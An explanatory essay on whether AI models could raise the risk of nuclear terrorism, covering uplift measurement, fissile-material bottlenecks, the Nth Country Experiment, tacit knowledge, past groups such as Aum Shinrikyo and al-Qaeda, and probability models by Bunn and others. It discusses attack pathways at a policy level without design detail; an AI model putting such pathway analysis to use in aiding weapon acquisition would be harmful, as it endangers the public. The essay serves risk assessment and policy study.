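# Could AI help terrorists build a nuclear weapon, and how does that risk compare with other AI harms?

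## What does it mean for AI to help a terrorist towards a nuclear weapon?

Nuclear terrorism is the use, or threatened use, of nuclear weapons or radioactive material by terrorists. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear bomb if someone supplied the material. No group is publicly known to have built one. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study ordered by Congress, says its committee knew of no case in the preceding fifteen years of terrorists acquiring a nuclear weapon, whether stolen or home-made.

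Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a great deal of physics and engineering to anyone who asks. Since 2023, some companies and officials have feared that this could make up for the expertise that non-state actors lack (people or groups, such as terrorist organisations, that are neither governments nor acting for one). How seriously to take this fear depends on what one means by "nuclear weapon" and "help", since each can mean several quite different things.

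### Three devices, two of them nuclear bombs

A terrorist group might steal a weapon from a state's arsenal or be given one by a government. Such weapons can be reliable and small enough to move, with an explosive power of up to hundreds of kilotons (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT). The National Academies treat this route as highly unlikely.

An improvised nuclear device is a crude bomb, built outside a state arsenal, that produces a nuclear explosion. It would probably be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield, and its makers would run a real risk of setting it off by accident. In a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

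A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, typically using an ordinary explosive such as dynamite. According to *Dirty Bombs*, a 2022 fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the dynamite would usually hurt people more than the radiation would, and a nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. The agency calls a dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption" because it spreads fear and leaves an expensive clean-up. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find one buried in a Moscow park. It was a small package of explosive and caesium-137, and he revealed it to show that his side could carry out such an attack.

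A dirty bomb cannot turn into a nuclear bomb because the two use different materials. Certain atomic nuclei split when a neutron strikes them, and each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Material that can sustain this chain reaction in a nuclear explosion is called fissile material. The main kinds are separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, in which enrichment has raised the share of the isotope U-235 to 20% or more. Every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. The caesium-137 and cobalt-60 that hospitals and factories use give off radiation as they decay but cannot sustain a chain reaction, so no quantity of them makes a nuclear bomb.

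The world has plenty of fissile material, and governments hold nearly all of it. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 metric tons of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. States without nuclear weapons held about 4 tons of the uranium and owned about 47 tons of the plutonium, most of which belonged to Japan. The National Academies conclude that a terrorist group could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state were complicit, the state's controls failed or the state itself failed.

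The worry about AI therefore centres on the improvised device. Stealing a finished weapon depends more on access than on knowledge of physics, and a dirty bomb requires much less technical knowledge. A group that wants to build an improvised device might plausibly have the will and the money but not know how, although even then the National Academies say the biggest barrier is getting the material, not the expertise.

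### Help compared with what?

Uplift is the increase in someone's chance of causing harm with an AI model, compared with the best help they could get without it. Written as a subtraction, with P for probability:

*uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best help available without it)*

People who leave out the second term can overstate how much AI helps. For example, a chatbot that explains nuclear fission correctly gives its user information that an encyclopaedia would also provide. The table shows how much the comparison matters. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and each is a group's chances of success in a million.

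| What the group already has | Chance without AI | Chance with AI added | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| A search engine | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| A search engine and a technical library | 25 | 34 | 9 |
| All of these and a hired expert | 200 | 204 | 4 |

The same model gives a thirtyfold increase in the top row and 2% in the bottom row, so people who are alarmed about AI and people who aren't could each quote the row that suits them. The top row is the least realistic, because almost everyone who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine. Uplift here means a difference and not a ratio, because thirty times a tiny chance is, in this example, still a tiny chance.

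The bottom row is more debatable. It rests on the assumption that a group with an expert has little left to learn from a model. But an expert may also be the person best able to ask good questions and spot bad answers, in which case the uplift could be larger there than anywhere else in the table. Uplift depends on both the model and the user, so no single figure applies to the model alone.

Researchers measure uplift against different baselines, so an uplift figure means little unless the reader knows which one was used. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare people who have a model with people who have only public tools, which in their experiment meant the internet and an ordinary search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI policy often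 treats as one category.) For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift experiments or were running them. The comparison group had basic internet search in some of those experiments, and human experts or different software in others.

The baseline also changes over time, because ordinary tools now have AI built into them and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep improving. One of the specialists called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten successive models raises the group's chance of success by 5 in a million over the previous model. Each test against the previous model would find only that slight uplift, but after all ten the group's chance would have risen by 50 in a million. Testing against a fixed baseline, such as the internet of 2020, would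 show the total increase. But it would measure the effect of AI as a whole, while a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much that one model would add.

### Having the information, giving it out, and making a difference

A worrying chatbot transcript can raise three separate questions: whether the model can produce accurate information, whether it will give that information to someone who means harm, and whether the information would let that person do something they couldn't do before.

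OpenAI (2023) built the first two questions into its Preparedness Framework, its plan for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. It planned to score each model without safeguards, using versions adapted to bring out their most dangerous capabilities, and again with safeguards in place. A model that scored badly on the first test and well on the second would contain dangerous information that the safeguards kept from users. OpenAI also tried to address the third question in the framework's risk levels. A model was "low" risk if it was about as useful to a weapon-maker as textbooks and search engines, "medium" if it gave meaningful extra help to people who were already experts, and "high" if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, to create a known threat.

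An AI model can help people write good plans without improving much on what they could do with only the internet. In the nuclear part of the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, participants with little or no nuclear training played a smuggler and wrote plans for acquiring and moving nuclear material. Specialists rated 26% of the plans written with the model's help as reaching an expert level of instruction. But people with the model did not outscore people with only the internet by enough to count as "material" uplift. That required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit. The experiment also did not test whether the model helps people build a bomb, since nobody had to plan that.

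Information may change little partly because of tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to convey in writing. Someone can read many books about welding and still weld badly. In biology, where researchers have studied the matter most, skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) started from this premise. In this pilot study, Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of such work tried laboratory tasks, some with an AI model and others with only the internet.

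A chatbot might still help with tacit knowledge, because unlike a book it can respond to the particular thing that has just gone wrong. OpenAI listed tacit knowledge among the kinds of help that would raise a model to "medium" risk, and said that a model might explain variations on a step more flexibly than existing resources do. Only experiments can show how far a chatbot's advice can replace months of practice, and results from biology may not hold for metalwork or explosives.

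### From "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to AI policy

The idea that knowledge alone might enable anyone to kill on a mass scale is older than chatbots, but its best-known early version treated nuclear weapons as an exception. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials, and that their products could copy themselves. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required, "at least for a time", highly protected information and raw materials so rare that they were practically unavailable.

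Language models could help with the information needed to build a nuclear weapon. They don't make uranium less rare, although one could imagine them helping a group plan how to get it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reversed Joy's contrast in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The secret would eventually have leaked. Out of millions of people able to use it, a few would have wanted to, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, and cities would have been destroyed until governments resorted to extreme surveillance or order collapsed. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real bombs need fissile material, which is hard to produce.

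The same paper describes a milder scenario, "moderately easy nukes", in which five semi-skilled people working for a year could produce one bulky, low-powered bomb. Bostrom doubts that this would bring down civilisation, since most cities would probably survive. But he thinks the threat from a well-funded terrorist organisation would grow substantially, and gives as examples al-Qaeda in 2001 and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, in 1995. AI could therefore matter a great deal even if it only made bombs somewhat easier to build for the few groups that have money and want one. Hanson (2018), an economist, doubted in his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, that technology was pushing the world towards "easy nukes" at all, and warned about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance to prevent them.

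Nuclear weapons entered AI policy in 2023, mostly as part of the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. That September the AI company Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which dealt with large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". This is an all-or-nothing test of uplift. The example of deliberate misuse in Anthropic's announcement was terrorists or states making bioweapons. In October President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The think tank CNAS (2023) highlighted the order's list of dangerous capabilities, which included "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. OpenAI's framework followed in December and put all four kinds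 of weapon in a single risk category.

OpenAI grouped the four dangers partly for "operational efficiencies", not because it had found them to be alike. In the same document, it called for drastic action especially on chemical and biological risks, because their material requirements "are not as onerous". The US government also divided the subject. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, said in a 2024 GZERO interview, *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, that the president had asked about all four threats but that her office's report dealt mainly with chemical and biological ones, where AI was further along. She said the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. Public discussion has thus been most limited on nuclear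 weapons, which most people find the most frightening.

### How much risk, and how much attention?

Two separate questions remain. How much does AI raise the risk that terrorists will set off a nuclear bomb? And where does that increase rank among the other harms AI might do?

The size of the increase in risk matters a great deal. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that AI added one chance in a million each year of an attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected toll would be one death every ten years. If AI added one chance in a thousand, the expected toll would be a hundred deaths a year. A government might reasonably leave the smaller risk to the people who already guard nuclear material, but it would be foolish to do so with the larger one. Even the larger risk could rank low if the same models added more to the danger of an engineered pandemic. An increase too small to rank high might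 still justify a cheap precaution.

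## What would a terrorist group have to do, and which steps depend on knowledge?

To attack a city with an improvised nuclear device, a terrorist group would have to obtain fissile material, build a working device and take it to the target, all before the authorities found out. Failure at any of these would stop the attack. How much AI could add to the danger therefore depends on which steps it makes easier and how much those steps already hold groups back.

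Most specialists think that getting the material is the bottleneck, the step that most limits a group's chance of success. They disagree more about the building step, where knowledge matters most.

### Why a group would need somebody else's material

Bomb material does not occur naturally in usable form. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, and nearly all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment has to separate these two isotopes, which are chemically almost identical, and governments tightly control the details of efficient methods. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor and then separated from intensely radioactive waste. The radiation makes separation plants so hard to repair that some commercial ones closed soon after they opened, even in advanced nuclear states.

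Bunn and Wier (2006), who take the threat of nuclear terrorism very seriously, call it "virtually inconceivable" in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* that a terrorist group could produce either material on its own. They cite a 1998 US Department of Defense estimate that producing the material accounts for 90% of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 90% of its budget on this task. The think tank CSBA judged that making the material themselves was the hardest and least likely of four ways terrorists might acquire a nuclear weapon.

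Knowledge is only one of the things a group needs to produce material for a bomb. Iraq had money, scientists and state backing, but it still had not made enough material for one bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Even if a chatbot explained enrichment perfectly, a terrorist group would still need a plant, a workforce and years of undisturbed operation.

That leaves material that a state has already made. A government could hand some over, but Bunn and Wier think this unlikely, because the victim might trace the material to its source and retaliate. The National Academies make the same point about American nuclear forensics, the analysis of a captured or exploded weapon to identify who could have made it. They also list circumstances that might still tempt a state, such as war, political instability, corruption or a financial crisis. A state sponsor could provide components and know-how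 as well as material, so it would probably make more than one step easier. Bunn and Wier think it more likely that thieves would take material a state had guarded badly, then use it or sell it.

A group at this step is limited by access and secrecy, and perhaps by money if it hopes to buy. General scientific knowledge does little to help it get past guards. AI might conceivably help in other ways, though with planning rather than physics. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the possibility of such help.

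### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out how far published science would take a newcomer who wanted to design a nuclear bomb. After France became the fourth country to get nuclear weapons in 1960, analysts began to call the next one the "Nth country", and the laboratory named its project after the term. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967.

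The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and had little or no experience with nuclear physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and any unclassified source, but no secret information. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. The managers worried that an expert's raised eyebrow might tell the team they were on the right track.

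The young physicists chose the harder of the two bomb types the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. At the end, James Frank, a veteran weapon designer, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

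This is the best evidence that secrecy about design was never much of a barrier to able people, and it dates from long before the internet. Dobson and Selden also knew that a bomb was possible, an advantage that the Manhattan Project's scientists lacked and every later group has shared.

Nobody built the weapon, although the design apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, and the only test was hypothetical. The physicists never had to handle dangerous material, find out why a part had come out wrong or hide from the police. They also assumed that the imaginary state they were designing for had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. According to one appendix, facilities to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus some $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. Plutonium was by far the largest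 expense, whereas the design work had occupied two people at a time for most of its length.

The three were also not typical physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

A terrorist group with recruits of that quality would not need a language model to understand the published literature, though a model might save it time. A group with less able recruits is the more interesting case, but the experiment provides no evidence about it. A model that explained the physics, did the calculations and caught mistakes might take such recruits further than a library would. It might also give an opinion on whether they were on the right track, which Livermore deliberately withheld from Dobson and Selden. They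 did not learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing. A group with no expert of its own could get an answer from a chatbot much sooner, but would have trouble knowing whether to believe it.

### Who could turn a design into a device?

In 1977, the Office of Technology Assessment described the smallest team that might be able to build a crude bomb. The team would need at least one person able to find and understand the published work in several fields, and a "jack-of-all trades technician". It would not need access to secret literature, and its equipment would cost less than a million dollars.

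Later estimates of the cost are higher but still within reach of a rich organisation. In 2006 the nuclear specialists Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis put it at under $10 million for a team with the skills and access to highly enriched uranium (Waterman, 2006, *No Real Terror A Bomb Threat*). They named getting the material as the most important obstacle. The cost of building a bomb is therefore unlikely to be what has stopped a group like al-Qaeda.

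A language model could more plausibly replace the reader in the 1977 description than the technician. It can summarise the literature of several fields for someone who knows only one of them. It can also advise a technician, but someone still has to do the physical work.

Ten years later, five veterans of the American weapons laboratories, including Carson Mark and Theodore Taylor, gave a more guarded answer in *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987). Bunn and Wier call this perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment, partly because the five had differing views and had to negotiate a joint statement. They concluded that people who had never worked on nuclear weapons could build a crude device if they met several requirements. The team would need knowledge and skills beyond those of a group that hijacks a vehicle or raids a plant. To have a bomb soon after getting the material,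 it would have to prepare carefully for a considerable time beforehand, and the stolen material would have to be in the form it had prepared for.

Mark and his colleagues were much more doubtful about a small, sophisticated weapon. They thought a "fly-by-night terrorist group" could not produce one, although a team trained and equipped by a government conceivably might. Even then, nobody could be sure the weapon would perform as its builders expected, since experienced weapon laboratories still got surprises. Readers can easily mistake this for doubt about every kind of bomb. The University of Vermont's debating notes, *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, present extracts from the paper under that title, even though the extracts include its conclusion that newcomers could build a crude device.

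Bunn and Wier argue more forcefully for that conclusion. They quote and reject a critic's 1998 argument that a small terrorist group would hardly find it easier to build a bomb than countries with vast resources, such as Iraq, which had struggled to do so. They say Iraq had spent its billions mainly on producing material, which a group with stolen material would not have to do. They add that a state wants weapons that are safe, reliable and small enough for a missile or an aircraft, whereas a terrorist group might settle for one crude device that was none of these.

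They also offer some practical evidence. A Princeton undergraduate designed a bomb for a paper in the 1970s and got an A, and the government then classified the paper. Joe Biden, then a senator, asked the three US weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the material could make a crude bomb. The laboratories said yes, and a few months later they showed senators a device they had built from parts that anyone could legally buy, complete except for the nuclear material. The student's paper is another design that nobody built. The Senate demonstration shows that the parts were available, but not that a beginner could have put them together, because the builders were among the world's leading experts.

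Bunn and Wier conclude that if a sophisticated group got enough material, there would be "few grounds for confidence" that it would fail. They do not predict that such a group would probably succeed, and they agree that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt. Bunn told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the task would take some physics, considerable knowledge of explosives, some ability to machine material and an organisation able to concentrate on one project for a long time. Of these, only the physics can be learned mainly by reading.

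### How much skill can nobody write down?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) doubted that books and blueprints could be enough to build a nuclear weapon. They were mainly interested in disarmament. If building the weapons depends on skills that people pass on in person, the world could partly lose the ability once the last designers retired, and later generations would have to reinvent the bomb. The same argument applies to terrorists, who would also start without those skills.

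Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Its founders expected the work to be easy once the fissile material arrived. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because putting the bomb together would be so straightforward. According to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. In less than three years, the technical staff grew to about 3,000. Some purified plutonium, which the plan had not included, but many worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

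MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, reports that designers insisted human judgement was necessary even when they had programs of up to a million lines running on the most powerful computers. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* adds that an American laboratory takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer.

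Their third line of evidence is the experience of countries that tried to copy a bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by the war. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

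Dennis gives two further cases. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own programme. In the 1950s Livermore, the laboratory that later ran the Nth Country Experiment, had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, and its first two test devices still failed. However, its designers were attempting something completely different from the Los Alamos weapons, so the failures are weaker evidence of how hard it is to copy a working design.

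MacKenzie and Spinardi list reasons not to push their own argument too far. Earlier programmes have shown everyone else roughly how hard the job is. Some of the necessary skills exist in civilian nuclear power and ordinary military work, so a group might recruit people from there. There may also be simpler routes to a crude weapon. They wrote in the newspaper that nothing they found ruled out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly.

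That concession removes much of their apparent disagreement with Bunn and Wier. Los Alamos needed so many engineers partly because its bomb had to fit inside a bomber and work the first time it was used in war. Later governments also wanted arsenals. A group that wanted one crude bomb would avoid some of these problems, but not all of them.

Sources still disagree about how much of the difficulty disappears once a group has the material. The most sceptical source, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a focus on access to material "dangerously mischaracterizes" the challenge, because specialised know-how from long hands-on experience matters too. Dennis takes a middle position. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but doesn't stop it.

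The history of state weapons programs supports Dennis, since the countries that struggled to copy a bomb did eventually get one. But they had years, secure sites and the freedom to fail and try again. A terrorist group would have little of this, and a delay that a government could tolerate could be fatal to people in hiding. No group is known to have had enough material to test this, so any estimate of a group's chance of success is largely a guess.

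How much a model could help depends partly on how much of the missing skill people can put into words. Somebody may be able to describe a skill even if nobody has written it down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make a similar argument about biology and say that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Even if they are right, a nuclear group would have fewer chances to practise, because its most important ingredient would be scarce and stolen.

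### Delivery and staying hidden

Delivery depends less on science than the earlier steps do. A crude device would be heavy, but Bunn and Wier think a van or truck could carry it, so the group would not need a missile or an aircraft. The group would still have to transport the device without being noticed and keep its nerve. Bunn and Wier argue that border controls can make smuggling riskier but cannot close every route. The device might also fail or go off by accident on the way.

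The need for secrecy limits every step. Thieves may attract attention when they take the material, a seller may be working for the police, and any recruit could talk. Bunn and Wier acknowledge that testing with explosives would make discovery more likely, especially for a group without a friendly government to shelter it. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that American intelligence followed South Africa's bomb programme in reasonable detail, even though it was fairly small and covert. Bunn and Wier argue, however, that the team assembling a crude device could be much smaller than South Africa's programme, perhaps no bigger than a single al-Qaeda cell.

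This makes tacit knowledge matter in a second way, because a group that has to learn by trial and error risks discovery for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a group building a bomb has a 5% chance of being discovered each month. Its chance of staying undiscovered is about 54% over one year and 29% over two. If AI advice cut the work from two years to one, it would nearly double the group's chance of finishing unnoticed, even if it didn't improve the bomb. Replacing a hired expert with a chatbot would also remove a possible informer, but the group would then be sending its plans to a company's computers unless it ran its own model.

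### What help with one step does to the whole

Since every step has to succeed, the chance that an attempt ends in an attack is the product of the chances at each step:

*P(attack) = P(getting the material) × P(building a working device once the group has the material) × P(delivering the device once it works)*

Each factor includes the chance of staying hidden during that step. Suppose the three factors are 0.01, 0.3 and 0.5, numbers made up for illustration. The overall chance of success is then 0.0015, or 15 in 10,000 attempts. The table shows how that chance changes when one step gets easier.

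| Change | Material | Building | Delivery | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| Building twice as likely to succeed | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Building certain to succeed | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Material twice as easy to get | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Material certain | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Help with building a device matters even if material is the bottleneck. Doubling the chance of building a working device doubles the overall chance of success, just as doubling the chance of getting the material does. But the chance of getting the material has more room to rise. If that chance is 0.01 and the chance of building a device is 0.3, help with building can multiply the overall chance by at most about 3.3, however good the AI, because no chance can exceed 1. Help with getting the material could in principle multiply it by 100. One extra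 percentage point on the material step also adds thirty times as much to the overall chance as one extra point on the building step.

The ceiling of 3.3 comes from the assumption that a group with material already has a 30% chance of building a bomb. Someone who puts more weight on tacit knowledge might say 3%. The overall chance would then start at 0.00015, and perfect help with building would multiply it by 33. Someone who finds Bunn and Wier's case more convincing might say 60%, in which case perfect help would raise the overall chance by only two-thirds.

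So people who think terrorists could already build a bomb fairly easily have the least reason to worry about AI teaching terrorists how. People who think it is very hard have more reason to worry, but only if AI can supply the kind of skill they believe books cannot. In both cases, perfect help with building would raise the group's overall chance of success to the same 0.005, because its chance of getting the material would still be only 0.01 and its chance of delivering the device 0.5.

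Multiplying averages in this way can understate the risk if groups that are better at one step are also better at the others. Suppose one group has no chance of getting material or building a device, while another has a 0.02 chance of getting material and a 0.6 chance of building a device. Their average chances are 0.01 and 0.3, as in the table. But the second group has a 0.006 chance of carrying out an attack, so the average for the two is 0.003, twice the figure in the first row. Some overlap of this kind is plausible, since the organisation and money that help a group get material would also help it recruit people who can build a device. A state sponsor would have a similar effect.

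The ceiling also applies only to each attempt, and AI could increase the number of attempts. A group that believes it could never build a bomb has little reason to look for uranium. If AI made building one easier, or merely made it seem easier, more groups might try. Suppose one group would have tried in a given decade without AI, and AI doubles the chance of success at the building step and leads two more groups to try. If all three are equally capable, the expected number of attacks rises sixfold, from 0.0015 to 0.009. If the two new groups each have only a tenth of the first group's chance of getting material, it rises to 0.0036, or 2.4 times as many. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether groups have stayed away from nuclear weapons because they doubted they could build one, could not find the material, or never much wanted to.

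## How likely was nuclear terrorism before AI?

Before AI, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo stood out among terrorist groups because they had both an interest in nuclear weapons and the means to seek them. Neither is known to have obtained fissile material. Specialists relied on this limited record and their own judgement to estimate how likely an attack was. Their estimates ranged from less than one in a million per attempt to nearly 90% per decade, so how much AI adds to the risk depends heavily on which estimate one starts from.

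### The groups that tried

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) argues that before the late 1980s, probably no terrorist group both wanted a nuclear bomb and had some chance of getting one. He thought one or two such groups existed by 2006.

US Senate investigators estimated in 1995 that the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about a billion dollars in assets and tens of thousands of followers, many of them in Russia. It recruited science graduates and bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it looked for uranium. Bunn notes that it also tried to buy nuclear weapons or material on the black market. These efforts failed. The cult had no means of enriching natural uranium, and nobody is known to have sold it a weapon or weapons-usable material. It turned to chemical and biological weapons instead. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on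 the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people, and the police then arrested its leaders.

Aum had money, scientists and a strong desire to cause mass destruction, but it failed to get the material for a bomb. A chatbot that explained bomb physics would not have changed that. But because Aum never got the material, no one knows whether its scientists could have built a device.

Specialists disagree about how hard al-Qaeda tried to get a nuclear weapon. According to the National Academies, it carried out explosive tests in Afghanistan with non-nuclear material, and tried to steal nuclear material and recruit scientists. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist John Mueller goes through the best-known episodes and argues that such accounts read too much into thin evidence. Al-Qaeda members supposedly tried to buy uranium in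 Sudan in about 1993 and got a fake. That story comes from a defector who had stolen $110,000 from the organisation, and the alleged buyer denies it. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two Pakistani nuclear scientists, but they knew about processing nuclear material, not designing bombs, and Pakistani intelligence officers described the talks as "academic".

After the Taliban fell, American experts went through documents from Afghanistan and found no credible sign that al-Qaeda had a weapon or fissile material. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, reportedly said that al-Qaeda's bomb effort never went beyond searching the internet. His claim is hard to reconcile with the explosive tests, and he had reason to play the effort down. A computer that al-Qaeda left behind gives a better idea of its priorities. The group had set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research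 on weapons of mass destruction, mainly for crude chemical work.

Even so, al-Qaeda might have tried harder if it had kept its base. In *Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2018) attributes its lack of progress to the American campaign that destroyed its camps and killed or captured most of its leaders. He argues that the survivors spent most of their time trying to stay alive. A memo on an al-Qaeda laptop seized in 2004 suggests another reason. It told members to "make use of that which is available" and not to waste time despairing over what was out of reach. If that attitude was general, al-Qaeda held back partly because its members believed they couldn't get a bomb, and AI could weaken that belief.

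The evidence on later groups is weaker still. Allison mentions that Belgian police found Islamic State agents had surveillance footage connected with a nuclear research centre, which he calls suggestive. Roecker works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for better nuclear security. His *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* points to "accelerationists", extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society. One such American group, the now-disbanded Atomwaffen Division, expressed interest in nuclear weapons. His examples are good evidence of interest, but none of these groups had anything like Aum's resources.

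### Allison's warning and Lugar's survey

In 2004 Allison published *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe*, perhaps the most influential warning on the subject. He wrote that unless governments did much more, terrorists were "more likely than not" to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years. Allison later explained that early readers had urged him to add the estimate because officials would want to know how likely an attack was while they were in office. It was his best judgement rather than the result of a calculation. He also bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and was happy to lose.

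Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had helped create the American programme to secure Soviet weapons, surveyed specialists in late 2004 and early 2005. His office approached 132 of them, and 85 took part. The 79 who answered the main question put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29.2% on average. The median was 20%, and answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

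This question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists. In a separate question, 79% of the experts said terrorists were the more likely attackers. The 79% is a share of experts, not the probability they gave to terrorists being responsible, so the two figures can't be multiplied to get a 23% chance of nuclear terrorism.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) found more problems with the survey. Lugar and his staff chose experts they knew and did not ask them to explain their numbers. About 16% of the answers to the ten-year question fell between 50 and 59%, compared with little more than 1% in each of the neighbouring bands. Many people had therefore probably just written "50%", and some of them may have meant that they had no idea.

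Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who cited it ignored the warning. The environmental group Bellona ran a headline giving a 70% chance of a "nuclear terrorist act" in the next decade (included in an appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024), but 70% was Lugar's upper figure for the combined risk of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks.

When Lugar asked whether terrorists were more likely to acquire a finished weapon or to make one from stolen material, 55% of the 82 respondents chose making one. Booker and colleagues point out that, with so few respondents, this is statistically no different from an even split. The question bears on AI because its help with building a bomb would matter much less if terrorists managed to get a finished one.

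### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, broke the problem into parts. His model estimates how many groups might try, how often they would try and how likely each attempt would be to succeed. In his numerical example he used these values:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups willing and able to try | 2 |
| Chance that each makes a serious attempt in a given year | 30% |
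| Chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or material | 20% |
| Chance of turning what it obtains into a working bomb | 40% |
| Chance of delivering the bomb and setting it off | 70% |

The 20% is an average over theft, purchase and a gift from a state. Two groups with a 30% chance each make 0.6 attempts a year between them. The rest of the calculation is:

*chance that an attempt ends in an attack = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056*

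*chance of an attack in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034*

*chance of an attack in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 0.29*

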